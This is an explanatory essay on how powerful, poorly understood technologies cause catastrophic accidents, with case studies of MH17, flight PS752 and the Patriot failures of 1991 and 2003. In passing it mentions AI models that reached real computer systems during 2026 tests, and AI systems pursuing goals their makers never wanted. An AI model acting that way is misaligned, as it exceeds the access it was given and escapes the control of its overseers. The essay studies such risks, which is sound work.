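# Powerful technologies that are not fully understood, as a source of catastrophic accidents

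## The argument and the terms it uses

Some of the most serious technological accidents since the Second World War happened while people were running a powerful system that they did not fully understand, or running it in conditions its makers had not designed or tested it for. The systems differ widely and include missile batteries, nuclear reactors, a hydrogen bomb and, in 2026, AI models that reached real computer systems during tests. Some researchers have drawn a general argument about dangerous technology from cases like these, and others now apply that argument to advanced AI.

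The argument is that a technology can be powerful enough to do great harm before anyone understands it well. People use it anyway, and sooner or later someone uses it outside the conditions its makers know. Nobody can reliably predict what it will do there, and some of the surprises will be accidents. How bad the accidents get depends on how powerful the technology is, which is separate from how well anyone understands it.

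Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) make a similar argument in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. They score a technology on its energy level, meaning the energy it produces or has available, and on its "knowledge gap", the distance between how well people understand the technology and how widely they use it. Nuclear power, space travel and some chemical plants count as high energy, while transport and mining count as medium. Plotting one score against the other gives a rough estimate of the potential for catastrophe, which is highest for technologies that combine high energy with a wide gap. A mature technology has little or no gap so long as trained people run it, and Williams and Yampolskiy use this to explain why failures tend to become rarer and milder as a technology ages. Computers count as low energy, like household appliances, even though their software might run a reactor's cooling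 system. Williams and Yampolskiy therefore ask separately how much damage a hostile person could do with whatever the software controls.

Technologies can become powerful before they are understood, partly because people learn a technology's effects by using it. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) restate an old dilemma: a technology is easiest to control early on, but nobody understands its effects until it is in wide use. The dilemma is less severe in some cases. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, societies have tended to manage risks better where someone has identified the mechanism that causes the harm, even if the technology is new. Hazards from research, as opposed to technology already in use, are also among the better-managed ones, although a 1954 bomb test and the AI incidents of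 2026, which all happened during testing, are exceptions. The argument therefore concerns harm whose mechanism people have not worked out, or have worked out but not explained to the operators. It is weak if read as a claim that new machines are dangerous because they are new.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, told Breaking Defense in *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) that the people who make these mistakes are often clever, but the opacity of the technology limits what even they can understand. *Technology Roulette* (2018), his report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), applies the argument to military technology. He expects that complex, opaque, novel and interactive technologies will produce accidents, and that the American security establishment will on occasion lose control of what it creates. New technologies also spread quickly to other countries,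 which will probably set lower safety standards and spend less on meeting them.

### Outside the envelope, or outside the makers' hands

A system running "outside its designers' competence" can mean two things. The system may be running in conditions its designers never planned or tested for, such as lower temperatures, longer runs, higher speeds or a connection to something new. Having the designers at the controls would not help much then, since they do not know what will happen either. The phrase can also mean that the people running the system lack knowledge its designers have. In that case the conditions may be ordinary, and a designer at the controls would have seen the trouble coming.

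"Makers" are the people and organisations that design, build or train a system. "Operators" are the people who run it. The term also covers the commanders and managers who decide where and how to use the system, because they often make the decision that matters. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses "operators" in a similarly broad sense, for those who set the parameters for a system's autonomous functions, who monitor it "however distantly", and who would presumably answer for an accident.

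The design envelope is the range of conditions, configurations and uses for which a system's makers designed and tested it. Regulated industries have their own terms for roughly the same idea. Nuclear engineers use the term "design basis". According to Sõnaveeb, an Estonian dictionary portal, this covers the conditions and events that designers explicitly took into account so that a plant can withstand them without exceeding authorised limits. For self-driving cars, the term is "operational design domain". *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, lists weather, geography, time of day and traffic as possible limits.

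A portable petrol generator is an everyday example. Its makers designed it to run outdoors. If somebody runs it in the garage during a power cut, nothing in it breaks and the engine runs as well as it would on the lawn, but the house fills with carbon monoxide, a gas without colour or smell. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) reports in *Winter Storms Aren't Over* that carbon monoxide from portable generators kills nearly 100 people a year in the United States, that open doors and windows do not give enough ventilation, and that victims may pass out before they recognise the symptoms. According to CPSC's *Carbon Monoxide Information Center*, many people do not realise that one generator can give off as much of the gas as hundreds of cars. Both meanings apply here, because the garage is outside the envelope and the householder does not know something that the maker knows.

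The makers of a generator know where its envelope ends, but for more complicated systems the boundary is partly a guess. Downer (2019) explains in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* that an endless number of factors might matter to a test and testers can control only some of them, so any test may differ from the world in a way that nobody has thought of. When Boeing tested the fuselage of its 737 airliner, engineers pressurised and depressurised a half-section 150,000 times, twice the design life, and found no major cracks. As Downer (2010) points out in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, they tested a new, properly glued fuselage in a dry laboratory. In 1988 an old, imperfectly glued one that flew short hops through the salt air of Hawaii lost eighteen feet of its skin in flight. The test had covered the number of flights but not the salt or the bad glue. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the same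 point about design in general in *Unsafe at any AUC*, arguing that a real system can easily behave in more ways than its designers assume to be possible.

### Four kinds of knowledge gap

From here on, "knowledge gap" means a fact about a system's behaviour that matters for safety and that makers, operators or both do not know or do not act on. This differs somewhat from Williams and Yampolskiy's use of the term. There are four kinds of gap, and the distinction matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

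Some accidents happen because of something nobody knew. Downer calls an accident epistemic when an assumption behind the technology turns out to be wrong, although engineers had good reasons to hold it. He expects such accidents mostly in highly innovative systems, where engineers have little experience to draw on, and he expects them to repeat until someone finds the cause. Two de Havilland Comet airliners crashed within four months of each other in 1954 because fatigue cracks had started at the corners of their square windows. The first had gone down in the sea, and investigators could not work out why. Once they had traced the failure to the windows, later aircraft were built with oval ones.

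In other cases, engineers understand each part of a system well but do not know what the parts will do together. A stuck valve is routine, and so is a failed warning light, but no one may have considered both happening at once along with a third small fault. The sociologist Charles Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal accidents" because, he argued, some such combination is bound to occur in a large enough system.

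Makers may also know something that operators do not, as with the generator. Boeing's 737 MAX, a later version of the same airliner, is in part another example. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. Kroll and colleagues note that the subsystem worked differently in key respects in the airliner, and that pilots were not told about the differences before a series of fatal accidents. This lack of knowledge is in principle the easiest to fix, because the knowledge exists and only has to be passed on, but it recurs whenever a technology reaches new owners faster than the training does. That is one reason Danzig worries about how quickly military technology spreads.

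Another kind of gap involves limits that people know about but disregard, or fail to make up for in use. These count as gaps in knowledge because what one part of an organisation knows often never reaches the people deciding in another, and for them it might as well be unknown. According to Downer, the British sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters in the 1970s and found that unheeded warnings had come before every one. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that people knew the hazards before the well-known disasters they discuss, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described one way this happens, which she named the normalisation of deviance. People break a safety norm, nothing bad follows, and after enough repetitions the breach becomes the norm. Barkett and colleagues add that pressure to deliver speeds this up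 by shifting the burden of proof from those who think the system safe to those who doubt it. More research would do little to prevent accidents of this sort, because the relevant research already exists.

Sorting a real accident into one of these kinds can be hard, and scholars disagree about famous examples. Downer thinks that many warnings look like warnings only afterwards. Complex machines depart from their engineers' predictions all the time, nearly always harmlessly, and there may be no way to tell beforehand which departure will lead to a failure. If he is right, some accidents that look like disregard were really ignorance, and hindsight makes the people involved seem more careless than they were. An accident can also be hard to classify because knowledge changes over the life of a machine. Downer observes that the flood defences at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan worked as designed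 in 2011, but the design assumed too low a figure for the largest possible tsunami. That figure reflected the best seismology available when engineers designed the plant, though he concedes that by 2011 it arguably no longer did. People may therefore have failed to act on a danger that was unknown when the plant was designed but became known over the following decades.

### Accident, misuse and catastrophe

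An accident is harm from a technology that the people in charge of it did not intend, even if the act that caused it was deliberate. Someone may deliberately fire a missile at a misidentified target, or switch off a safety system to finish a job, without wanting the deaths that follow. Misuse is the use of a technology in order to do harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes much the same distinction. Its *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* defines an accident as "any unintended event, including operating errors, equipment failures and other mishaps", with actual or potential consequences that are not negligible, and places theft, sabotage and other malicious acts under security.

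Accidents involving weapons need a more careful definition, because weapons are meant to cause harm. UNIDIR defines them as cases where a weapon harms unintended people, or causes harm at an unintended time or place. It also distinguishes accidents from failures, since a system can fail without hurting anyone. Under the definition of an accident, if an AI system pursues something its makers never wanted and does damage along the way, the damage is an accident, even if the system's behaviour appears purposeful.

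The distinction between mistakes and attacks matters in practice because, as Danzig argues in his CNAS report, deterrence reduces attacks but does nothing about mistakes. He told Breaking Defense that "error is as important as malevolence". In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in eight. The count is weak evidence of the proportion of malicious incidents today, because it is old and the database holds only what people chose to report.

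An accident is catastrophic if it kills many people or does damage on a regional or global scale. This definition sets no exact number for "many", and the argument does not depend on one. None of the historical cases was global in scale, and some were not catastrophic by this definition, so any prediction of a worldwide accident has to extrapolate from them.

The cases range from accidents in which users lacked a fact that someone else knew and could have told them, to accidents in which nobody knew it, including the technology's makers. The second kind is the harder problem and the most directly relevant to AI.

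## The shooting down of flight MH17 in 2014

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine as it flew from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur. All 298 people on board died, including 80 children. The missile was a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft weapon, fired from a farm field in territory held by separatists who were fighting the Ukrainian army with Russian support. They called their territory the Donetsk People's Republic (DPR).

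Findings by courts and investigators show that a common explanation from July 2014 is mostly wrong, although the people who decided to fire did lack something important. According to that explanation, untrained rebels had got hold of a weapon too advanced for them and did not understand it, which would make MH17 a plain case of operators lacking knowledge that the makers had.

### How a Buk battalion works

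A Buk is a group of vehicles that work together. *Transcript of press conference JIT MH17 on 8 February 2023* (2023), from the Joint Investigation Team of the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine, lists eleven vehicles in a full battalion: a command vehicle, a radar vehicle, three launchers without radar and six launchers with their own radar. Soldiers call a launcher with its own radar a TELAR, for "transporter erector launcher and radar". Its crew is usually a commander, two operators and a driver. The commander talks to battalion or brigade headquarters and is the only person on board with authority to launch a missile.

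In a full battalion, the radar vehicle searches the sky in all directions and detects aircraft at long range. It reports them to the command vehicle, where officers track the air traffic, pick out the threats and assign each one to a launcher. The assigned TELAR points its own radar, which covers a narrower slice of sky, at the target and follows it. Once the commander fires, that radar keeps its beam on the target and the missile steers towards the reflection until a fuse sets off the warhead close to the aircraft. Launchers without radar depend on a TELAR to guide their missiles.

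Along the way, the system tries to identify the aircraft by sending a coded radio query. Friendly military aircraft carry equipment that answers automatically with the right code. A correct answer shows that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one proves very little, because the aircraft may be hostile, a friend with broken equipment, or an airliner that never carried the military equipment. Somebody has to work out which it is from the aircraft's height, speed and course, known air routes, or a call to air traffic control.

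A TELAR can search, track and fire without the other ten vehicles, but its crew then lack the long-range view of the sky and the officers who interpret it. They see a target later and in a narrower field, with less time to watch how it behaves. They may still have a radio, but it helps only if someone at the other end has better information than they do. Even a complete system does not guarantee a correct identification. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, with a far more elaborate radar and a full crew, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

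### What the lone launcher could not tell its crew

In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, decided in July 2025, the Dutch government told the European Court of Human Rights that the radar of a TELAR operating by itself could positively recognise only its own side's military aircraft, which it marked as "friend". It marked everything else, including MH17 and other airliners, as "foe".

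Russia did not dispute this evidence in the earlier proceedings on whether the court could hear the case, and it took no part in the later proceedings on the merits. The evidence came from one of the parties, and Russia had little reason to argue about what its launcher could do, since it denied that the launcher had been there. The evidence is therefore weaker than if it had survived a challenge from opposing experts. But Russia's army uses the Buk, so Russia was well placed to correct a false description. The account also fits how such identification equipment generally works.

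The court then applied two rules of the law of war. The principle of distinction requires armed forces to attack only combatants and military objects, and the principle of precautions requires them to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. The crew of a TELAR working alone cannot make that check with its radar, so the judges held that using one this way breaks both rules unless the crew can identify the target some other way.

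Russia gave the court no information about whether the crew had any other means of identifying the target. It had also refused to tell investigators who the crew were or to let a Dutch magistrate question the commander of the brigade that owned the launcher. The judges inferred that nobody had taken any further steps to verify the target, and found that the launch was an indiscriminate attack. A court may reasonably hold silence against a state that alone has the facts, but the inference is weak evidence of what happened inside the vehicle. Russia's silence would have looked the same if the crew had relied on, for example, a mistaken report from a spotter on the ground.

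The court's findings about the Russian authorities depend less on guesswork. Russia had sent a launcher that could not tell civilian from military aircraft into an area where airliners were still flying, and the judges held that the authorities knew or ought to have known of the danger. The Dutch government listed four things Russia could have done. It could have closed its own airspace near the border, which, with the airspace over Crimea already closed, would have kept flights bound for Russia out of the area. It could also have had air traffic controllers tell the launcher's crew when civilian aircraft were near, told Ukraine that the launcher was there, or sent a general warning to airlines. The court called these "the very minimum steps to be expected" and found that Russia had taken none of them.

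Warning Ukraine or the airlines would also have revealed a weapon whose presence Russia denied then and still denies. The judges did not base any of their findings on this, but it suggests that secrecy was part of the problem.

The same judgment explains why airliners were there. Ukraine had closed the airspace up to about 32,000 feet (ten kilometres) because the separatists' shoulder-fired missiles reached about six kilometres, but a Buk reaches 24. MH17 was cruising at roughly 33,000 feet, about a thousand feet above the closed airspace. The Joint Investigation Team found that the fighting had been moving to higher altitudes in the weeks before. Separatists shot down a large military transport aircraft, Ukrainian forces responded by flying higher, and the separatists then needed a weapon with more range. Each of these changes made military sense, but together they extended the fighting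 to the altitude at which airliners cruise.

### Who was in the launcher

*Life imprisonment for causing Flight MH17 to crash*, The Hague District Court's summary of its November 2022 verdicts, describes firing a Buk missile as a deliberate technical procedure that requires a highly trained crew. This makes it unlikely that rebels who did not understand the weapon fired it. The court also found that the launcher had come from Russia with a crew.

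The investigators identified fifteen distinctive features in pictures of the launcher taken in Ukraine on 17 and 18 July, and found the same features on a TELAR filmed in a Russian military convoy between 23 and 25 June. The convoy belonged to the 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, based in Kursk, and transport orders from officers' email accounts matched its route and number plates. The TELAR and its crew were collected near the Ukrainian border in the early hours of 17 July and were back at the same place the next day.

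Intercepted telephone calls suggest that the separatists knew they lacked people trained to operate advanced anti-aircraft systems. In early June 2014 Igor Girkin, a Russian who served as the DPR's "minister of defence", asked for "decent anti-aircraft systems with trained personnel". The Dutch government later argued in Strasbourg that the separatists had no specialists able to operate a TELAR and that training them would have taken several years.

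A small part of the early reading remains possible. The European Court of Human Rights concluded that either a member of the Russian crew or a member of the DPR had fired the missile. It did not decide which, because Russia was legally responsible for both. But the judges found that members of the 53rd brigade had been present when the missile was fired. Even if a separatist gave the command or pressed the button, trained soldiers were there who could have explained to him what the screen meant.

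Much else about the crew is unknown. The Hague court could not establish exactly what they did during the launch, who gave the order to fire or why they aimed at MH17. The investigators went through a list of 193 soldiers from the brigade who were near the border from mid-July. Across the brigade, they found 35 officers who may have been in the area and whose rank and position suggested they could operate a TELAR, along with seven other soldiers who had worked as Buk operators or drivers. Three officers were named as possibly involved, but their involvement was not confirmed. The court linked one telephone number to the crew, but it was in use in Ukraine only on the day of the crash, and nobody had tapped it. In February 2023 the investigators suspended their work because they had run out of leads they could follow without Russian cooperation.

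Investigators also do not know what happened to the launcher after it returned to Russia, or whether anyone had decided to lend it to the separatists before the convoy left Kursk in June. The timing of that decision matters for judging how carefully the deployment was planned, because a decision made weeks ahead would have left plenty of time to think about civilian air traffic.

### The knowledge gap that is left

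The system's most important limit was that a lone TELAR marks an airliner as a foe. Its makers must have known this, and a trained crew would be expected to know it too, because it determines how much they can trust the label on the screen. As far as anyone has shown, the launcher worked as designed, and nobody discovered a new property of the Buk that day. On this evidence, the case is mainly an example of people failing to compensate for a known limit.

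This is only probable, because none of the crew has given evidence. The Strasbourg court's phrase "knew or ought to have known" covers both an official who understood the danger and ignored it and one who never asked about it. The commanders who decided where the weapon went may have had some of the ignorance that early accounts attributed to the crew. Sergei Dubinskiy, a DPR commander, took the initiative in bringing the launcher to Ukraine and was in charge of getting it to the field. His subordinate Leonid Kharchenko arranged its escort and guards. Neither man had to understand its radar to do this, and the courts did not need to find out whether either of them did.

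Downer's warning about hindsight, that odd signals look like warnings only after something has gone wrong, applies less here than in many accidents. The machine had the same limit every time a crew switched it on without the rest of the battalion, so nobody had to pick out a meaningful anomaly from hundreds of harmless ones.

A second kind of ignorance concerned the airspace and had little to do with the weapon. The crew, if they believed their target was military, did not know that an airliner was passing overhead. Air traffic controllers knew where MH17 was, but not that there was a Buk beneath it. Either group could have prevented the disaster with the other's information, but they had no channel for sharing it, and better training on the TELAR would not have created one. The four measures that the Dutch government listed were all ways of sharing such information or of keeping airliners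 out of airspace where it was missing.

The TELAR was probably operating within its design limits mechanically, since its makers gave it its own radar so that it could fight alone if it had to. Fighting alone is reasonably safe for others where all the aircraft nearby are military. In airspace with regular civilian traffic and no contact with controllers, the same design endangers everyone who is not on its owner's side.

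### Whether it was an accident

There are good reasons not to call the downing of MH17 an accident. The Hague District Court convicted Girkin, Dubinskiy and Kharchenko of causing the crash and murdering everyone on board, and sentenced them to life in prison. It acquitted a fourth man, Oleg Pulatov, for lack of evidence that he had contributed to the launch. The court considered that a Buk cannot be fired casually and that anyone who fires one at an aircraft knows the people inside will die.

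The Hague District Court reached its murder convictions even though it thought the crew had apparently mistaken their target for a military aircraft. It held that this mistake made no difference to intent or premeditation. Soldiers in a war between states may have immunity from prosecution for killing enemy soldiers. The court's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) explains that the conflict was international because Russia had controlled the DPR since mid-May 2014. But Russia denied this and did not accept the separatists as part of its forces, so the accused had no immunity. On that reasoning, shooting down a Ukrainian military aircraft and killing its crew would also have been murder.

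The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the missile was "most likely" fired in the mistaken belief that the target was military. It did not decide whether an honest and reasonable mistake can excuse an attack on civilians, because nobody had shown that this one was reasonable. A mistake is hard to call reasonable if the people who made it did not try to avoid it.

If the courts are right about what the crew believed, nobody intended to kill the people on board MH17, so the shooting down counts as an accident even though the launch was deliberate. It was also a crime and an unlawful attack, since people can break the law by taking a risk they were not entitled to take, even if they did not intend the harm.

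The harder objection to calling the shootdown an accident is that the crew may have been reckless. Someone who fires at an unidentified aircraft, knowing that it could be an airliner, has in some sense accepted the deaths of its passengers, so "unintended" seems too kind a word. The European Court of Human Rights found "a cavalier attitude to the lives of civilians" on the part of the Russian state. Whether the crew shared that attitude depends on what they knew about the traffic above them and what their superiors had told them. "Accident" is the best available classification, but it should not suggest bad luck, and it assumes that the crew believed they were firing at a military aircraft. The courts thought this likely, but no member of the crew has confirmed it.

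### Russia's denial and the continuing cases

Russia denies any involvement. Four days after the crash, its defence ministry said it had evidence of Ukrainian Buks in the area and of a Ukrainian fighter near the airliner. In 2016 it disputed the launch site, and in 2018 it said the missile had been in Ukrainian hands since 1987. The Strasbourg judges found that information from the Russian inquiries had regularly been "at best inaccurate and at worst a complete fabrication". For example, the ministry's satellite images dated from different days than it claimed.

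In another case, the governing council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, voted in May 2025 that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under air law. This was the council's first ruling on the merits of a dispute between member states (ICAO, 2025). Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible* (2025) quotes Moscow's response that the ruling had "opportunistic political motives" and relied on fabricated evidence from Ukraine.

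Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in September 2025. *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026) sets out Russia's main legal argument. The Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on civil aviation, forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight, but another article preserves states' "freedom of action" in war. Russia says that the treaty therefore does not apply to what states do in an armed conflict, and that the council had no power to decide the case. This argument is in tension with Russia's claim that it had nothing to do with the shooting, although states often offer alternative arguments in case their first one fails. Pezzano thinks that an aggressor should not be able to use the war clause to escape its duties. He concedes that this would be difficult to apply to MH17, because there is no authoritative ruling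 that Russia was already committing aggression in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

The appeal was still under way in late 2026. *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), published on 5 November by the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ, reports foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova's statement that the case has reached the merits and that the council's decision is frozen in the meantime. She accuses the investigators and courts of bias and of ignoring Ukraine's role. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026), from September, repeats the call by five governments, including the Dutch and the Ukrainian, for Russia to cooperate.

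According to Nieuws.nl's 25 November report, *Kosten MH17-ramp voor overheid vorig jaar verder opgelopen* (2026), the three convicted men remain at large, and the Netherlands is still seeking their arrest and compensation for the families and the state. The Strasbourg court has yet to decide on compensation. The ICJ may change who is legally responsible under the aviation treaty, but Russia's appeal is unlikely to reveal what the missile crew saw on their screen unless Russia decides to make the crew available.

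### Ukraine International flight 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukraine International Airlines Boeing 737 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. After three days of denial, the government admitted that its forces had hit the aircraft by mistake.

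In its final report in March 2021, Iran's civil aviation authority attributed the shooting down of the airliner to a chain of errors. The crew of a mobile launcher had moved it and failed to realign its radar with north, so the radar showed targets more than 100 degrees away from their true direction. The operator mistook the departing airliner for an incoming threat. He tried to report it to his command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the permission his orders required.

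This would be a different gap from the one in the MH17 case. The Buk's label was misleading but correct by the system's rules, whereas the Iranian launcher was giving its crew false information without their knowing it. The Iranian case also differs from that of the Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003, where part of the problem was how the system classified the objects it detected. A crew can learn to distrust a label they know is crude much more easily than a bearing that looks normal.

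Canada, which lost 55 citizens, complained that Iran's report explained what had happened without giving the evidence needed to show why. Canada's Transportation Safety Board noted that the investigators belonged to the state whose armed forces had fired the missiles. A Canadian government forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but it blamed authorities well above the missile operator, who had put air defences on high alert and left the airspace open to civilian flights. In a civil case that Iran did not contest, an Ontario judge found it more likely than not that the missiles were fired intentionally.

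The misaligned radar is therefore a plausible explanation, but outsiders have not been able to check it properly. The decision to keep airliners flying is better established, and it is the closest parallel with MH17. In both cases, officials knew that missile crews were ready to fire but did not keep civilian aircraft out of their way. Iran, unlike Russia, admits that its forces fired, but it too is contesting the legal consequences. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have taken Iran to the ICJ. ICJ's *Fixing of the time-limit for the filing by the Applicants* (2025) records that Iran raised preliminary objections. In April 2025 Iran also appealed to the court against an ICAO decision, according to ICJ's *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom* (2025).

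## Two failures of the Patriot missile system, 1991 and 2003

The Patriot is an American anti-aircraft missile system that entered service in 1984. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an incoming Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In both wars the Army used the system in conditions its makers had not planned for, and nothing on the crews' screens warned them that those conditions affected the system.

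### The clock at Dhahran

The missile that hit a barracks near Dhahran on 25 February 1991 was a Scud, a Soviet-designed ballistic missile. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that the Scud also wounded 97 people and that no other attack in the Gulf War killed more Americans. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, checked the Army's explanation against the program code. Its report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) confirms that the fault was in how the computer calculated time.

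Engineers had designed the Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. A battery was meant to stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia, the Army used Patriots to guard fixed sites against Scuds, which fly at about 3,750 miles per hour, and crews left the batteries running for days. The one protecting the air base at Dhahran had been on for more than 100 hours.

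When a Patriot's radar detects something that could be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it should be when the radar next scans. The computer processes radar echoes only from a limited region around that point, called the range gate. If an object appears inside the gate, the computer treats it as a confirmed Scud and the battery can fire. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer filters out the echo of the real missile.

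The clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the computer on. To convert that count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by one tenth, which binary cannot represent exactly. Binary digits after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and a tenth is 0.000110011001100…, repeating forever, as a third does in decimals. The Patriot's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had only 24 bits, so the computer cut off the rest. That made its value for a tenth too small by about 0.0000000954.

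The calculated time therefore fell behind by about a ten-millionth of a second with every tick. An hour has 36,000 ticks, which adds up to an error of 0.0034 seconds. A hundred hours have 3.6 million:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud travels several hundred metres in that time. GAO calculated how far the gate would move:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
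|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which took about 20 hours. After 100 hours the shift was five times as large. GAO's distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would have been about 575 metres, still far too large for the system to track the missile.

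The error in the total running time mattered because the software converted time inconsistently, as the numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in 1992. Programmers adapting the Patriot to faster targets had put a more accurate time conversion into some parts of the software but not others. The prediction depends on the interval between two radar readings, and the same error in both would nearly cancel out, but the computer was subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one.

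### What the specialists knew

The crew could have removed the error by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. But nobody had told them how often to do it.

The Army's Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, had known about the problem for two weeks. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift in the gate after eight hours. The data came from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their Patriots. American commanders had decided not to use recorders, for fear of causing a shutdown. The office wrote a correction and released it on 16 February.

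The officials thought the Israeli case was unusual because they assumed other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a time. They never used the data to calculate how long a battery could run before it became useless, although the calculation was simple. If eight hours shifted the range gate by 20 per cent, 20 hours would shift it by 50 per cent. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because arranging wartime transport took time.

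The Army's project office knew that running time mattered but not how long crews were running their systems, and the crews didn't know how much it mattered. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), which traces military software accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software, blames a disconnect between Army users and contractors. GAO's chronology suggests that much of the disconnect was inside the Army, between the project office and the units in the field.

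The clock error explains why the battery did not fire, but correcting it might not have prevented the 28 deaths. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, compare the official success rates for Patriots in that war, 79 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent in Israel, with a congressional report that put the share of Scuds destroyed below 9 per cent. If the lower figure is right, the battery would probably have missed even if it had fired.

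### Why the computer classed a Tornado as a missile

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army used Patriots against ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, the Patriots had no general air-defence role but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answered a coded identification query. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile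 were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.

A correct answer to the query would have prevented the shooting, but the battery received none. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. The airmen had a procedure for flying home without working identification, but they did not know they needed it. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, which the battery had not loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this might explain the missing codes. Depending on the relay also left the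 crew with a poorer picture of the air traffic around them.

The crew's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system, and they had little reason to wait if they believed a missile was heading for their radar. American investigators found no negligence. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that they concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

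### Automatic mode and the second shootdown

A Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it does not fire until an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he reports that an engineer at one of the main contractors told him they had adapted the automatic mode's firing logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard was meant for nuclear war, where letting a warhead through was far worse than firing at something harmless. Patriots work lower down, where objects are harder to identify and many are friendly.

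An automatic mode is useful because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to direct every step of the response. But early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army at first instructed crews not to use it. That changed after 1991, when the mode seemed to have worked against Scuds.

Accounts differ on how the missile that hit the Tornado was fired. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched it, while Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries at the time fired automatically unless someone overrode them. In either case, the crew saw the same misleading symbol and had about a minute to prevent the shot.

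After the Tornado, commanders wanted to check targets again before any launch. They kept the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false report to electromagnetic interference. According to Hawley, the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but the computers were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker, searching for the missile, locked onto a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot was killed.

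*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports a different account from US Central Command. According to Central Command's summary, two Patriot batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the others more confident, and the command centre then ordered two launches. In this account the launches were deliberate, whereas in Hawley's the order to get ready had an unintended effect. The summary does not explain how the operators confused an aircraft with a much faster missile, which Hawley's false track would explain.

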